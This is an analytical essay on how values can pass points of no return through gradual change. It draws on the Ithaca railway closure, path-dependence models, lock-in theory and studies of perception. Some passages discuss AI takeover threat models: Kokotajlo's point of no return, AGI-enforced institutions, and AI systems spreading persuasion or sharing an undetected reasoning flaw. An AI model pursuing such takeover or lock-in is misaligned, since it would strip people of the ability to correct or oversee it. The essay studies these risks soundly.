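# Unnoticed points of no return in gradual value change

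## What a point of no return is, and how values reach one without a decision

Gradual value change is change in what people, institutions or machines treat as good or required, when it happens through many small steps and without a single collective decision. Most of it is ordinary, and a later generation that dislikes the result can reverse it. But some changes reach a point of no return, after which a specified group, using specified means, can no longer reverse them. A society can pass such a point without choosing to and without noticing. Economists, ecologists and philosophers have each described parts of this process, mostly in separate literatures.

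The standard small example comes from Ithaca, New York. In the 1950s a passenger railway served the town. It was slow and uncomfortable, but it was the only transport that ran in all weather. People took the car, the bus or the plane when they could, and the train when they had to. The fares did not cover the cost of the service, and the railway shut it down in May 1959. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) reports that the closure dismayed the commuters, although their own choices had caused it.

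Alfred Kahn, an economist at Cornell University in Ithaca, explained the result in a 1966 article called "The Tyranny of Small Decisions". Each traveller decided how to make one trip, and the railway used the total number of trips to decide whether to keep the whole service or end it. No single ticket could save or sink the line, so travellers had no reason to think about its survival when buying one. Yet each trip by car counted slightly against keeping the train, and the people who drove assumed that it would still be there the next year. Nobody asked them whether they wanted to lose the service. Kahn's general point was that when a hundred consumers each make a small choice, and the market adds these up into a large outcome, the same hundred would not necessarily have voted for that outcome.

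To test whether travellers really wanted the train, Kahn proposed that each ask himself how much he would pledge a year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the service. By this test, the market had failed to the extent that total pledges would have exceeded the fares people actually paid. His evidence that they would have was introspection. The ecologist William Odum, in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1982), made the stronger claim that most inhabitants would have preferred to keep the trains, but he cited only Kahn. The size of the loss is therefore unknown, but the mechanism doesn't depend on it. When people decide only about single trips, their choices can close a railway whether or not they want to keep it.

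Odum's own cases are larger. Between 1950 and 1970, hundreds of separate conversions of small tracts eliminated almost half of the coastal marshland in Connecticut and Massachusetts. He thought the public would probably have backed preservation if anyone had asked. The Florida Everglades lost their water as people added drainage canals, roads, retirement villages and wells for Miami one at a time. By 1982 he could not see how anyone would reverse the loss.

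In one respect, all these cases are easier to judge than a change in values. The Ithacans still wanted the train after it was gone, and we know there was a loss because they were dismayed. Suppose the years of driving had also taught them to think trains were a silly way to travel. The line would still have closed, but no resident would have reported a loss. They might have been right, but their contentment could not have settled the question, because it would have come from the same small steps that closed the line.

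This matters a good deal to people who hope that humanity will one day settle its deepest questions on purpose. The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity, once safe from extinction and comparable disasters, works out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have both argued for it. Proposals differ about how long it should take, and the EA Forum's *Long reflection* entry collects several: centuries or more (Ord), perhaps tens of thousands of years (Hilary Greaves and colleagues), thousands or millions of years (Wei Dai), perhaps a million (MacAskill). At any length it needs people who still find the question open, institutions that could act on an answer, and some surviving alternatives to compare. Gradual value change could remove any of these before anyone convened the discussion. Felix Stocker and Robin Hanson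 have pressed a neighbouring difficulty, which is that becoming safe would itself take large irreversible decisions about space settlement, world government and the enhancement of human minds. Those are the decisions that the reflection was for. (Whether so long a delay would be worth its price is a further dispute.)

### Where a society keeps its values

A society's values change when people change their minds, and also when people die and are replaced by others who think differently. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill counts this replacement among the main reasons no set of values has stayed dominant permanently. He cites Max Planck's suggestion that science advances as older generations die off, and wonders whether moral progress works the same way. If so, the power to choose the preferences of new minds, whether AI systems or eventually children, could end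 that progress, because each generation would make the next one agree with it. Parents and developers could bring this about without a tyrant, by instilling norms they each think are sound.

Other values are built into rules and machines. A constitution can keep requiring something long after most citizens have stopped caring about it. MacAskill describes an extreme version that uses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. In it, a dominant power trains an AGI to enforce a constitution, gives it control over police and military systems, and stores copies of it in many places. The power periodically reloads the original AGI to check that the successors in use still have the same goals, as if Americans could bring back Madison and Hamilton to ask what they had meant.

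Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that such institutions could last for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Digital error correction would preserve the stored text of the values, and a majority vote among many AI systems with slightly different histories would cancel out random drift in how they interpret it. They claim that this is feasible but say little about whether anyone would do it, and they allow that perhaps almost nobody would want to build an institution whose goal its founders could not later change.

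Values of this kind can shift even if their wording stays the same. Wei Dai, replying to Finnveden and colleagues, imagined a civilisation that has fixed the production of happiness as its permanent goal. One of its AI systems then finds a convincing but wrong argument that a new design would yield twice the happiness from the same resources. The argument exploits a flaw in reasoning that all the civilisation's AI systems share, so none of them catches the error. The civilisation now pursues something else while believing it has kept to its original goal. Finnveden broadly agreed that this is an open problem for any civilisation that keeps thinking about its values, and suggested redoing the thinking under many different conditions and having many reviewers check it. That would help against accidental errors, but less against a flaw that every reviewer shares.

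Some values are passed on through a way of life. A fishing village may never write down what a household owes its neighbours in a bad season, and few people there could state it. Children learn it by working beside adults who act on it. When the fishing stops, people eventually stop learning it, even though no law has changed and nobody has lost an argument about it.

Convictions, practices, and formal systems such as laws and trained machines can change separately, so an observer who watches one may miss changes in another. A statute can stay in force after people stop holding the belief behind it, and they canVkeep a belief after losing the practice that gave it meaning. The remedies also differ. Persuasion can restore a conviction, a legislature can repeal a law, and a developer can retrain a machine. Restoring a practice requires people who remember how it was done and others who are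 willing to live that way.

### Path dependence and lock-in

An outcome is path-dependent when it depends on the order or content of earlier events that could have gone otherwise. Almost everything in history is path-dependent to some degree. MacAskill compares history to a roulette ball, which moves wildly while the wheel spins and then settles into one slot. He uses the analogy to answer the common doubt that the effects of what people do now can last, given that civilisation has always been in flux. The analogy doesn't prove that history will settle, but he also gives reasons to think it could. Rulers have so far died, failed to fix the values of their successors, and left behind institutions that drifted from their purpose, and technology could remove each of these limits. He expects the variance in the value of the future to shrink by about a third this century, mostly through events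 other than human extinction or an AI takeover, though this figure is a judgement he does not derive.

Lock-in, the stronger idea, is a large and lasting reduction in the range of outcomes that remain likely. MacAskill rejects the stricter reading that the word suggests, a state that nobody can leave, because it misses some of the cases that worry him most. In one such case, a ruling group shapes society to its taste forever. Its members could change their views and then change the society, but they never do. If lock-in required change to be impossible, that society would not count as locked in.

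He prefers the definition that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman gave. A feature of the world locks in at a certain time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before that time and much less uncertain afterwards, when far fewer outcomes still have any real probability. Values lock in when powerful actors could once have ended up with many different ones but will now very probably stay within a few.

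In a 2023 interview quoted in *What is lock in*, Finnveden also defined the term by stability, saying that a property locks in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. This definition is simpler and suits a constitution that never changes, but it fits other cases badly. A society might settle permanently into a cycle of boom and bust, in which nothing stays the same from one decade to the next. Or one country might win lasting supremacy and then change its form of government many times, though the decisive thing was which country won. The definition by uncertainty covers both cases, but it is vague, since nobody has said how much uncertainty is "notable", and MacAskill accepts that no clear line separates lock-in from strong path dependence.

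A little arithmetic shows what the definition picks out. Suppose a society's values could end up in four ways, all equally likely. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and which comes out in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Four outcomes at 25 per cent each give log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Now suppose something happens after which one outcome has a probability of 85 per cent and the other three have 5 per cent each. The likely outcome contributes about 0.20 bits and the three others about 0.22 each, roughly 0.85 altogether. More than half of the uncertainty has gone. In effect the society has gone from four live possibilities to about 1.8, since 2 to the power 0.85 is 1.8.

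A society may look the same just after it passes a point of no return. The same people may hold the same mixture of opinions, under the same laws, as they did the day before. The change might be in the membership of a committee that will write the rules in twenty years, or in a standard that all later machines will have to follow. A survey of present values would not detect this change, because it affects how those values will develop later.

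All four outcomes in the example are still possible, but whether three of them keep a "real" probability depends on the cut-off. An assessor who ignores anything under 10 per cent will count one future, while an assessor who ignores anything under 1 per cent will count four. Entropy also doesn't measure how much the outcomes differ. It falls just as far when all four are nearly the same as when one is a paradise and another a prison, so MacAskill's variance in value is the better measure of what is at stake, though it is much harder to estimate. Uncertainty can also fall because somebody learned something. If the 85 per cent outcome was on its way all along and a historian has just worked this out, entropy falls even though no event has made the other outcomes less likely. A society has lost something only if things could really have gone otherwise, so the test for lock-in has to include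 the test for path dependence.

The reversal cost is what a named group would have to spend or give up to restore an earlier state or option, which probabilities don't measure. It can rise in two ways. Sometimes there is a threshold, a level of some condition at which a small further change moves a system to a different lasting state. The Ithaca line had one. While the railway was willing to carry the loss, one passenger fewer made no difference to anyone, but at some level of revenue the company closed the whole service. In other cases the reversal cost rises steadily without a threshold, which is gradual hardening. Odum's Everglades look more like this, since each canal and each retirement village adds a little to what a restorer would have to undo and some more people who would object.

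### The point comes before the event, and it belongs to somebody

Even when a change hardens gradually, there is a point of no return, because the resources needed to reverse it will at some moment exceed what a given group has. Let C(t) be the resources needed to reverse the change at time t, and M(t) the resources the group can bring to bear. The group's point of no return is the earliest time after which C stays above M. Nothing dramatic has to happen at that time, and the harm people fear may still be years away.

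In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), AI risk researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues that people who plan careers around AI risk should ask when it becomes too late for them to change the course of events, rather than when AI systems might take control of the world, as they tend to ask. A plan that takes effect after that date is useless, even if AI systems are not yet in charge. In one of his examples, a superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to make it safe, rival developers will soon have their own, and there is no time left to persuade them. Conquest might still take years, but the outcome would already be fixed. In another, many limited AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that a slowdown is politically impossible. In a third, AI is not very capable except at persuasion, and persuasion tools have made public debate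 so tribal that no government can take the risk seriously.

The last example is a case of gradual value change, and the economic one is close to it. Nobody decides to give up control in either example. Kokotajlo adds that influence might drain away over several years, and may have begun to do so already.

MacAskill reaches a similar conclusion by considering those who hold power. Suppose the leaders of a world government can make it very likely that they keep office for ten years. They use those years to secure another twenty, and those twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", and it means that the point of no return may come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control. If each round succeeds with a probability of 95 per cent, the leaders have about a 70 per cent chance of getting through seven rounds, which cover 1,270 years. For their rule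 to last indefinitely, the odds must improve quickly enough from round to round that the total remaining risk is small. MacAskill thinks technology would allow this. The history he cites, a list of purges and of leaders who extended their own terms, shows that rulers try to improve their odds, but not that they can keep improving them this quickly.

The best criticism of Kokotajlo's idea came from a reviewer on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI, in the comments on the post. The reviewer agreed that the time to act comes before the disaster, but objected to treating the point of no return as a fact about the world, because it exists only relative to a class of interventions. For example, if a 1-kilogram ball is dropped from a great height, the moment when it can no longer be stopped from hitting the ground depends on the net used to catch it. After t seconds the ball's momentum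 is 9.8t kilogram-metres per second, so a net that can absorb a momentum of X will hold if it meets the ball within X/9.8 seconds. (The reviewer calls X a force, but the calculation works only for momentum.) For the same fall, a net with a limit of 19.6 gives a point of no return at two seconds, and one with a limit of 49 gives five seconds. It would therefore be odd to use the point of no return to decide how strong a net to buy.

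The reviewer went further, arguing that real influence is so tangled that there is probably no identifiable point, only a long series of partial losses, some very old. Humanity lost a little influence when Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, did not drop everything in 1960 to work on controlling machines, and a little when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. Unlike a takeover, which would have a date, the point of no return could be located only through a long calculation full of assumptions about what people might have done. Another commenter noted that if the means are unlimited, there would never be a point of no return, because somebody could always, in principle, type out the code of a perfectly safe AI.

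Kokotajlo replied that he agreed with nearly all of this and had never thought otherwise. The post refers to the day "we" lose the ability to reduce the risk, so it was already about a particular group. He also said that he measures loss against the influence the group has now. By that definition, the point of no return comes when the group has lost most of its current influence, so it cannot already have passed, however much influence was lost earlier.

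The first half of the reply is fair, but the reviewer's complaint still holds, because "we" specifies a group but not the means its members have. People with the same aims but different means will pass the point on different days. The second half suits someone choosing what to do next, who can use only the influence he has, but it suits someone assessing gradual change less well. If each new assessor measures from the influence left on the day of the assessment, a decline over several generations may never look large. Anyone who uses the idea over long periods should therefore measure from one fixed date.

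An assessor therefore has to name what is lost, who could restore it, and by what means. In Ithaca, the point of no return depended on who was trying to save the rail service. A single traveller buying his own tickets could never have saved it, so he had no such point to pass. The travellers together could have saved it up to the closure, and perhaps for some time after, if they had organised the pledges that Kahn imagined. A state government with tax money could have brought the trains back even later. Anyone who says the loss of the railway became irreversible in May 1959 has chosen one of these groups without saying so. Similarly, in MacAskill's example, everyone under the ruling group may have passed a point of no return long ago, even though the group's own members never pass one.

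The means to reverse a change include the will to use them, which is the hardest part to judge. A 2025 discussion, *AI timelines and points of no return*, considered a proposed "soft" point of no return, at which people could still in theory switch off powerful AI systems but governments no longer have the will to do it. One commenter objected that political will may be absent now, appear later and vanish again, and asked in what sense anyone has then passed a point of no return. By the definition used here, nobody has, as long as the will might come back in time. But if firms and ministries build more of their work around the systems every year that the will is missing, switching them off gets harder, and resolve that would have been enough ten years earlier may no longer be enough.

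## Finding what holds a change in place

Many changes last a long time without becoming hard to undo. A town might keep a one-way street for sixty years only because nobody has asked the council to change it back, which the council could do in an afternoon. Other changes last because of continuing outside pressure. If a tax keeps people off sugary drinks, they may go back to them the year the government repeals it. A self-sustaining change creates the conditions that keep it going. Once enough people in a town drive, the shops move out to the ring road, and then people who would rather walk need a car too. Most people would then still have to drive even if petrol became expensive.

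How long a change has lasted is therefore poor evidence of whether anyone can still reverse it. An assessor can learn more by asking what would happen if the original cause stopped, or if someone pushed slightly in the other direction.

### Where the feedback comes from

Self-reinforcing feedback is a process in which a change makes further change in the same direction more likely. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) lists four sources of it, taken from the economist Brian Arthur, who wanted to explain why one technology drives out another. They apply just as well to social changes. Suppose a government switches its village schools from a local language to the national one. New textbooks and teacher training cost a lot to set up, so carrying on is cheaper than switching again. Teachers and pupils get better at using the national language with practice.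 Each speaker gains more from it as more people speak it. Parents who expect it to become dominant use it at home, which makes that outcome more likely.

Pierson objects to calling the set-up costs "sunk costs", as people often do. Economists use that term for money that is gone and that a sensible person should ignore. But the textbooks and trained teachers are still useful, and anyone who goes back to the local language will have to pay for their equivalents. Telling people to ignore sunk costs does not lower this cost of reversal.

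Pierson adds power, which Arthur's list lacks. People with authority can change the rules to give themselves more of it, and a small advantage can grow into a large one. At first they have to win open fights. Later their opponents expect to lose and stop fighting, and eventually many may come to accept the arrangement. Power relations become less visible as they become more unequal, so an assessor can't take a lack of protest as a sign that people are content.

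He says little about upbringing, though it may matter most for values. He cites the sociologist Karl Mannheim, who thought that early impressions tend to settle into a natural view of the world, and a marketer for America's National Football League who wanted to get a football into children's hands by the age of six, before somebody gave them a basketball. A marketer's hopes are weak evidence. But the loop is easy to see, since children who grow up with a norm become the parents and teachers who pass it on. (An AI model that learns from its users while they learn from it could form a similar loop.)

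Pierson thinks politics is especially prone to this. Someone with a bad employer can look for another, but nobody can opt out of a law, so even people who dislike a law build careers and habits around it. Starting a new party is worthwhile only if many others will join, so people tend to stay with the parties they have. Mistakes are also hard to trace. A firm with a poor product soon loses sales, whereas a poor policy may do harm years later through a long chain of causes, and people tend to filter out evidence against their existing view of politics. Even people who recognise a mistake have to deal with politicians who think short term and voting rules that favour the status quo, and there is usually no competing ministry that could replace a bad one.

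Pierson cites as evidence Theda Skocpol's 1999 count of American voluntary associations that had at some time enrolled more than 1 per cent of the population (or half that, for groups open to one sex). She found 58 since the 1830s, and 26 were still above that threshold, including ten of the 40 founded before 1900. These lifespans are impressive, but the count doesn't show what produced them. An association might last a century because each generation separately wants what it offers. To show feedback, one would have to know whether people joined because others had. One way would be to find associations that suddenly lost many members for some unrelated reason and see whether they kept losing them.

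### History that matters now and history that matters in the end

Even in a process with feedback, the past may not affect the long-run pattern. Page (2005), in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, separates two claims that people often confuse. A process is outcome dependent if earlier events affect what happens in a later period, and equilibrium dependent if they affect the long-run pattern. In early Stuart England, for example, eligible men took turns in elected office. Who held a seat at any time depended on who had held it last, but over many years each man held it about equally often, whoever went first.

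Suppose a society is always in one of a finite number of states, the chances of moving between them never change, and it can eventually get from any state to any other. The ergodic theorem shows that the long-run share of time it spends in each state then does not depend on where it began. The starting point can affect those shares only if at least one of these conditions fails.

Suppose a society alternates between a strict moral outlook and a lenient one. In each generation, it has a 1 per cent chance of giving up the strict outlook when strict, and a 3 per cent chance of giving up the lenient one when lenient. In the long run it will be strict three quarters of the time, whichever way it started. But the influence of the starting point takes 17 generations, or roughly 400 years, to halve. A change can therefore outlast every institution that might have reversed it and still have no effect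 in the long run. Anyone who calls a change permanent should say whether they mean that it will last through their grandchildren's lives or that it will last forever. The second claim needs much stronger evidence, showing either that the chances of switching have changed or that there is no way back.

Page also shows that increasing returns, the economists' name for this kind of feedback, are neither necessary nor sufficient for equilibrium dependence. Around 1900, petrol, steam and electric cars all became cheaper and more convenient as more people bought them. Page thinks petrol would have won if history had run a million times, because its feedback was much stronger. He asserts this rather than showing it, but the logic holds, because an option whose advantage grows fast enough wins from any starting point.

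In other cases the past matters because one thing crowds out another. Easy profits from oil can remove the incentive to build any other industry, and Page thinks this exclusion often has a larger effect than the feedback that people credit. Values can be crowded out in a similar way. If a school gives more hours to exam subjects, it has fewer left for music or religious instruction, and those may disappear even though nobody has turned against them.

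### Hardening without a decisive step

The simplest model of lasting dependence on the past is the Polya urn. An urn holds one red ball and one blue one. Somebody draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this many times. Each red draw makes another red draw more likely. The share of red balls eventually settles at some value, and at the start every value between 0 and 100 per cent is equally likely.

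Pierson concludes from this urn that sequence is crucial. Page replies that the order of past draws makes no difference to what comes next. Three red draws followed by a blue one leave the same balls in the urn as a blue draw followed by three red ones, and each sequence has a probability of 1 in 20. Page therefore calls the urn "phat dependent", an anagram of "path", and keeps "path dependent" for processes in which order matters. They disagree less than it seems. Once we know how many balls of each colour were drawn, the order tells us nothing more, but an extra blue ball has more effect if it is added at the beginning, when it makes up a third of the urn, than after a hundred draws.

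If the urn holds r red and b blue balls, the final share of red has an expected value of r/(r + b) and a variance of

rb / [(r + b)²(r + b + 1)].

With 9 red balls and 3 blue, the variance is 27/1,872, or about 0.0144. The standard deviation is the square root of that, about 12 percentage points.

| Red and blue balls now | Expected final share of red | Standard deviation | Expected share if the next draw is blue | Blue balls needed for an even mix |
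|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 50% | 29 points | 33% | 0 |
| 9 and 3 | 75% | 12 points | 69% | 6 |
| 90 and 30 | 75% | 4 points | 74% | 60 |

With 9 red balls and 3 blue, blue still has about a 3 per cent chance of ending up in the majority. With 90 red and 30 blue, the chance is less than one in ten million. In this gradual hardening, none of the 108 draws in between was decisive. A group's point of no return depends on how many blue balls it can add. If red keeps its three-quarters share, a group with 20 blue balls can restore an even mix until the urn holds 40 balls, and a group with 60 can do so until it holds 120.

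The share of red is 75 per cent in both of the last two rows. If red stands for support for a norm, an opinion poll would give the same result in both societies, although one could easily change its mind and the other almost certainly won't. To tell them apart, an assessor would have to count whatever corresponds to the balls, such as the laws that assume the norm, the people who make a living from it, and the families who have raised children by it.

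The mix of balls in the urn becomes harder to change because no balls are ever removed. Page describes a variant in which each added ball leaves after a fixed number of periods, so the urn's size is limited and later draws can always reverse the mix. Societies also lose old commitments when people die or laws expire, so it matters whether those commitments disappear as fast as new ones arrive.

### A change with a threshold

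A short equation shows how a threshold works:

dx/dt = h + x − x³

Here x is a society's position on some norm, with −1 for the old norm and +1 for the new one, dx/dt is how fast that position is changing, and h is outside pressure towards the new norm. The term x represents feedback, which moves a society further towards whichever side it already leans to. The term −x³ stops this movement from continuing for ever. Without outside pressure, x can rest at −1 or +1. It can also balance at 0, but the slightest disturbance would move it away.

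Now let the pressure rise slowly. When h reaches 0.2, x has only moved from −1 to about −0.88, and if the pressure stops there, x goes back to −1. At h ≈ 0.385, x is about −0.58. If h rises any further, there is no resting place left on the lower side, and x climbs all the way to about 1.15. (The resting places are the points where h = x³ − x. For negative x, the right-hand side is never larger than 2/(3√3), which is about 0.385.)

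If the pressure now stops, x settles at +1 and the old norm does not return. To bring it back, somebody would have to push the other way until h fell to about −0.385. That is a total swing of 0.77, twice the rise that caused the change. This need for a larger push to undo a change than to cause it is called hysteresis. A government that can stop promoting the new norm, but can't campaign against it, passes its point of no return when the old state vanishes.

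Reforms therefore work differently in the two models. If somebody pushes x slightly below +1, it drifts back up as soon as he stops. A large enough push would move it to the other side, where it would stay without further help. In the urn, nothing pulls the mix back after somebody adds a blue ball. The expected share of blue stays slightly higher, and many small efforts add up, though each does less than the one before. So if small reforms keep fading, reformers may be facing a threshold and might do better to save their resources for one big attempt. If small reforms last but achieve less every year, acting now is better than waiting.

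Nobody can measure h or x for a real society's values, and 0.385 has no meaning outside the equation. Researchers have derived warning signals from equations of this type, but these signals are useful only if a threshold exists.

### When a lasting change counts as a mistake

A self-sustaining change is not necessarily bad. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence by how much has gone wrong. In the first degree, the path does no harm. A man who parts his hair on the left by chance may do so for life and be no worse off. In the second, people come to regret the path, but nobody could have known better when they took it. In the third, somebody knew or could have found out that another path was better, and there was a feasible way to get the better result. Liebowitz and Margolis call this last kind of error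 "remediable". They think that only remediable errors count against markets, and that these are rare because anyone who knows better can make money by correcting them.

Liebowitz and Margolis start their argument from an example of Arthur's. The first person to adopt technology A gains 10, while the first to adopt technology B gains 4, but B becomes the better choice once more than thirty people use it. If each person looks only at his own immediate gain, everybody picks A. Liebowitz and Margolis turn the technologies into two towns. A landowner in town B could pay the first firms to come and recover the money later through higher rents. If he expected a hundred firms, he could spend up to 2,090 on attracting them, while a landowner in town A could spend only 1,450, so the better town should win.

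Their history of video recorders fits this optimism. Sony's Betamax went on sale in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS arrived in 1977 with a longer playing time, and within months it was outselling Betamax. Betamax's early lead did not lock it in as the standard, and buyers chose the format that did what they wanted.

The QWERTY keyboard is the more famous case. Paul David, an economic historian, argued in 1985 that it was worse than August Dvorak's later layout. In his account, QWERTY survived because nobody learned Dvorak while Dvorak machines were scarce, and nobody stocked the machines while so few people could use them. He repeated a claim that typists who switched would recover the cost of retraining within ten days of starting. Liebowitz and Margolis disputed the history in 1990. Another critic, Deirdre McCloskey, asked why an insurance company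 with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to change keyboards.

David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, called this test circular because it assumes that markets would correct any failure. The most profitable choice for one firm, given the existing typists and machines, may differ from what would have been best for everybody. David also asked why his side had to prove that the losses were large when the sceptics had never shown that they were small. He is right that the test can't show whether a different start in the nineteenth century would have been better. But it does count against the ten-day figure, because if retraining paid off that quickly, a large employer could have profited from retraining its own typists without waiting for anyone else to switch.

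David's own standard of proof for path dependence is more useful for judging gradual value change. It requires showing that several distinct paths were open, each stable enough that people would not soon have drifted back to a common one. It also requires showing that people did not deliberately choose between the paths as a group, or that whoever did choose gave little weight to the consequences that interest us now. David adds that a single fork followed by lock-in is an idealisation, and that real histories pass through a series of forks.

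The landowner's remedy works much less well for values. Pierson points out that nobody can patent a new institution or raise venture capital against the good it will do in fifty years. Nobody owns a moral outlook either, so nobody can subsidise its first adopters and profit later.

A deeper difficulty with the word "remediable" is that a change in values can alter the standard used to judge it. Both sides of the keyboard dispute agree that a good keyboard is fast to type on and cheap to learn, and using QWERTY has not changed their minds about that. But suppose that over sixty years a country stops expecting adults to look after their elderly parents at home. The oldest generation might see an avoidable loss, since a modest allowance would have kept the custom going. Their grandchildren might find the custom oppressive and be glad it has gone. The change is an error of the third degree by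 the old standard but was never an error by the new one. Liebowitz and Margolis compare the total benefits of each path, but here the change has altered what people count as a benefit.

The grandchildren's approval can't settle the question, just as the Ithacans' approval couldn't have if they had learned to find trains silly. But the grandchildren may have learned something, such as how hard the custom was on the daughters who did most of the work. It helps to ask whether they can give reasons their grandparents would have had to take seriously, and whether they know the old custom from experience or only by reputation. If the answers don't settle the question, an honest assessor gives both verdicts and says which standard each one uses.

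Changes that nobody noticed also tend to be excusable under the three degrees. If no one knew that a choice was closing off a better path, the error is of the second degree, and Liebowitz and Margolis consider regret about such errors naive. But they count an error as remediable if someone could have obtained the information. Whether an unnoticed loss was anybody's mistake therefore depends partly on how hard the information would have been to obtain.

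### Whether everything washes out

Anyone who objects that the effects of present choices will fade over time believes, in Page's terms, that there is always a route back and that the chances of taking it don't change much.

MacAskill's Forethought essay gives several examples of how technology could stop power and values from changing. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself, and the regime would not have faced a succession. A believer who could edit his own mind might make his faith immune to evidence. If star systems turn out to be much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever settles them first could keep them. Once people have invented everything that can be invented, new inventions will no longer threaten those in power.

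MacAskill also finds an inconsistency in the common position that effects fade over time but that we should prevent an AI takeover for the sake of the distant future. A civilisation run by AI systems would probably carry on after the takeover, so the takeover would make the distant future worse only if who won power still mattered long afterwards. People who hold this position therefore already accept that some effects last.

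Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, adds that emperors and dictators could not watch everybody, and that droughts and other natural events upset their plans. He thinks technology could remove these obstacles too, especially if people existed as software. An open society keeps getting chances to lock itself in, and even a brief lock-in may become permanent. If the chance were only 1 per cent per generation, the probability of lock-in would pass one half after 69 generations. This assumes that lock-in would last, and Karnofsky says he is far from confident. He names competition between societies as the cause of change most likely to end it, because an attack from outside could still bring down a government that had complete control at home.

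Continued competition might not keep the future open, though. The most productive and aggressive beings might fill the galaxy however things began. The objector would then be right that the effects of present choices don't last, but the result would be a single outcome that nobody had chosen.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that long life brings stable values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, and their values often change a great deal. Software never ages, but it decays even though programmers keep rewriting it. These examples suggest that immortality isn't enough to keep values stable, but they are weaker evidence that values would drift under a ruler who keeps an original copy of his values and checks his successors against it, which no city or firm has ever been able to do.

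Others doubt the history behind MacAskill's view. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he compared society to molten glass, which people can shape now but which may cool and set. His model was China, where many schools of philosophy competed before Confucianism won and the culture hardened. In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, Schliesser (2022) objected that MacAskill offers no measure of how plastic a society is, and that the book itself describes the present as homogeneous, with a single global culture. One commenter thought that values had been far more diverse before European colonisation, which would mean that much of the hardening has already happened.

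Schliesser is right that a measure is missing, but homogeneity is a poor substitute. The urns with 12 and 120 balls are equally mixed, and a society in which nearly everyone agrees might still change its views easily if little depends on the agreement.

His point about institutions is stronger. The Chinese schools flourished during the Warring States period, when no empire could impose one of them. So perhaps the culture hardened because of political unification rather than age. Schliesser adds that technology need not make values more alike, since writing produced an explosion of different ideas. He also says that MacAskill's case for permanent institutions depends on the great powers agreeing to set one up, which would be close to world peace. The paper MacAskill cited includes that route, but a single dominant country could also set one up without anyone else's agreement.

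Asterisk's review of *What We Owe The Future* criticizes MacAskill for sometimes settling for an existence proof, such as Confucianism lasting for thousands of years. Such a case shows that influence can last, but not how often it does, or whether Confucianism sustained itself or needed emperors and examiners to keep enforcing it.

If political unity hardens a culture, some proposed cures could make things worse. MacAskill wants institutions strong enough to limit competition between values while people reflect on them. Hanson expects competition to make values converge eventually, but he thinks they would converge much faster under a central power with the authority to regulate the competition.

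## Why small steps go unnoticed, and how to check for it

An assessor can look for what holds a change in place only after somebody has noticed the change. People fail to stop small steps for different reasons, which call for different remedies. Sometimes nobody notices that anything has changed. Sometimes people notice, but each step seems too small to resist. And sometimes they see the whole change and dislike it, but nobody is responsible for stopping it.

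### When nobody perceives the change

People judge a case partly by comparing it with others they have seen recently, so when bad cases become rare, milder ones may start to look bad. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, tested this on 21 Harvard students. Each student saw 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue and judged whether each one was blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the other, that share stayed at half for the first 200 dots, then fell in stages to 6 per cent. By the end, the second group called dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while the first group's judgements stayed the same.

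The effect still appeared when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become rarer, when they asked students to be consistent, and when they also offered $10 to the five most consistent. It was about as strong when blue dots became rare all at once rather than gradually. When the researchers made blue dots more common instead, the students' idea of blue narrowed.

Eighty-four other students played members of a board that decides which experiments researchers may run on people. They read 240 short proposals, a third of which were unethical according to people surveyed beforehand. For some of the students, that share later fell to about 4 per cent. These students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, such as one to give volunteers an itch-causing plant as a supposed remedy for itching.

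A real board could therefore become stricter without anyone deciding it should. The opposite case matters more for the loss of a value. If bad proposals became common, a board might start to see moderately bad ones as normal. But Levari and colleagues tested that direction only with dots.

The effect also has limits. People who search for a rare target usually become less willing to report one, and so miss more of them. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* cites a comparison of the two effects by Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) for the finding that the direction of the shift can depend on whether people are told after each answer if they were right. People seldom get such feedback on moral judgements, so these are probably more like judgements about the dots. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* describes the same widening in what people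 count as mental illness, though the effects were small. None of these experiments shows that such shifts add up over decades.

People can change their minds without remembering how much they changed. Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, asked students whether spanking is an effective way to discipline a child, and picked 128 who had clear views for or against. Seven to eleven weeks later, the students each read a one-sided text, gave their view again, and tried to recall their first answer. On a nine-point scale where 1 is the strongest form of a student's original view, those who read a text against their view moved from 2.23 to 4.02 on average, but recalled having started at 3.58. They had moved 1.79 points but remembered moving only 0.44, about a quarter as far. A second experiment with 117 students gave almost the same fraction.

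Some of this is probably an artefact, because people selected for extreme answers tend to give milder ones the next time. Even students whose text agreed with them drifted from 2.06 to 2.48. But those students misremembered their first answer by only 0.42 points, compared with 1.35 for the students who had read an opposing text. A larger objection is that the question was about a fact, and most of the students had little at stake in it. People may remember their deepest commitments better.

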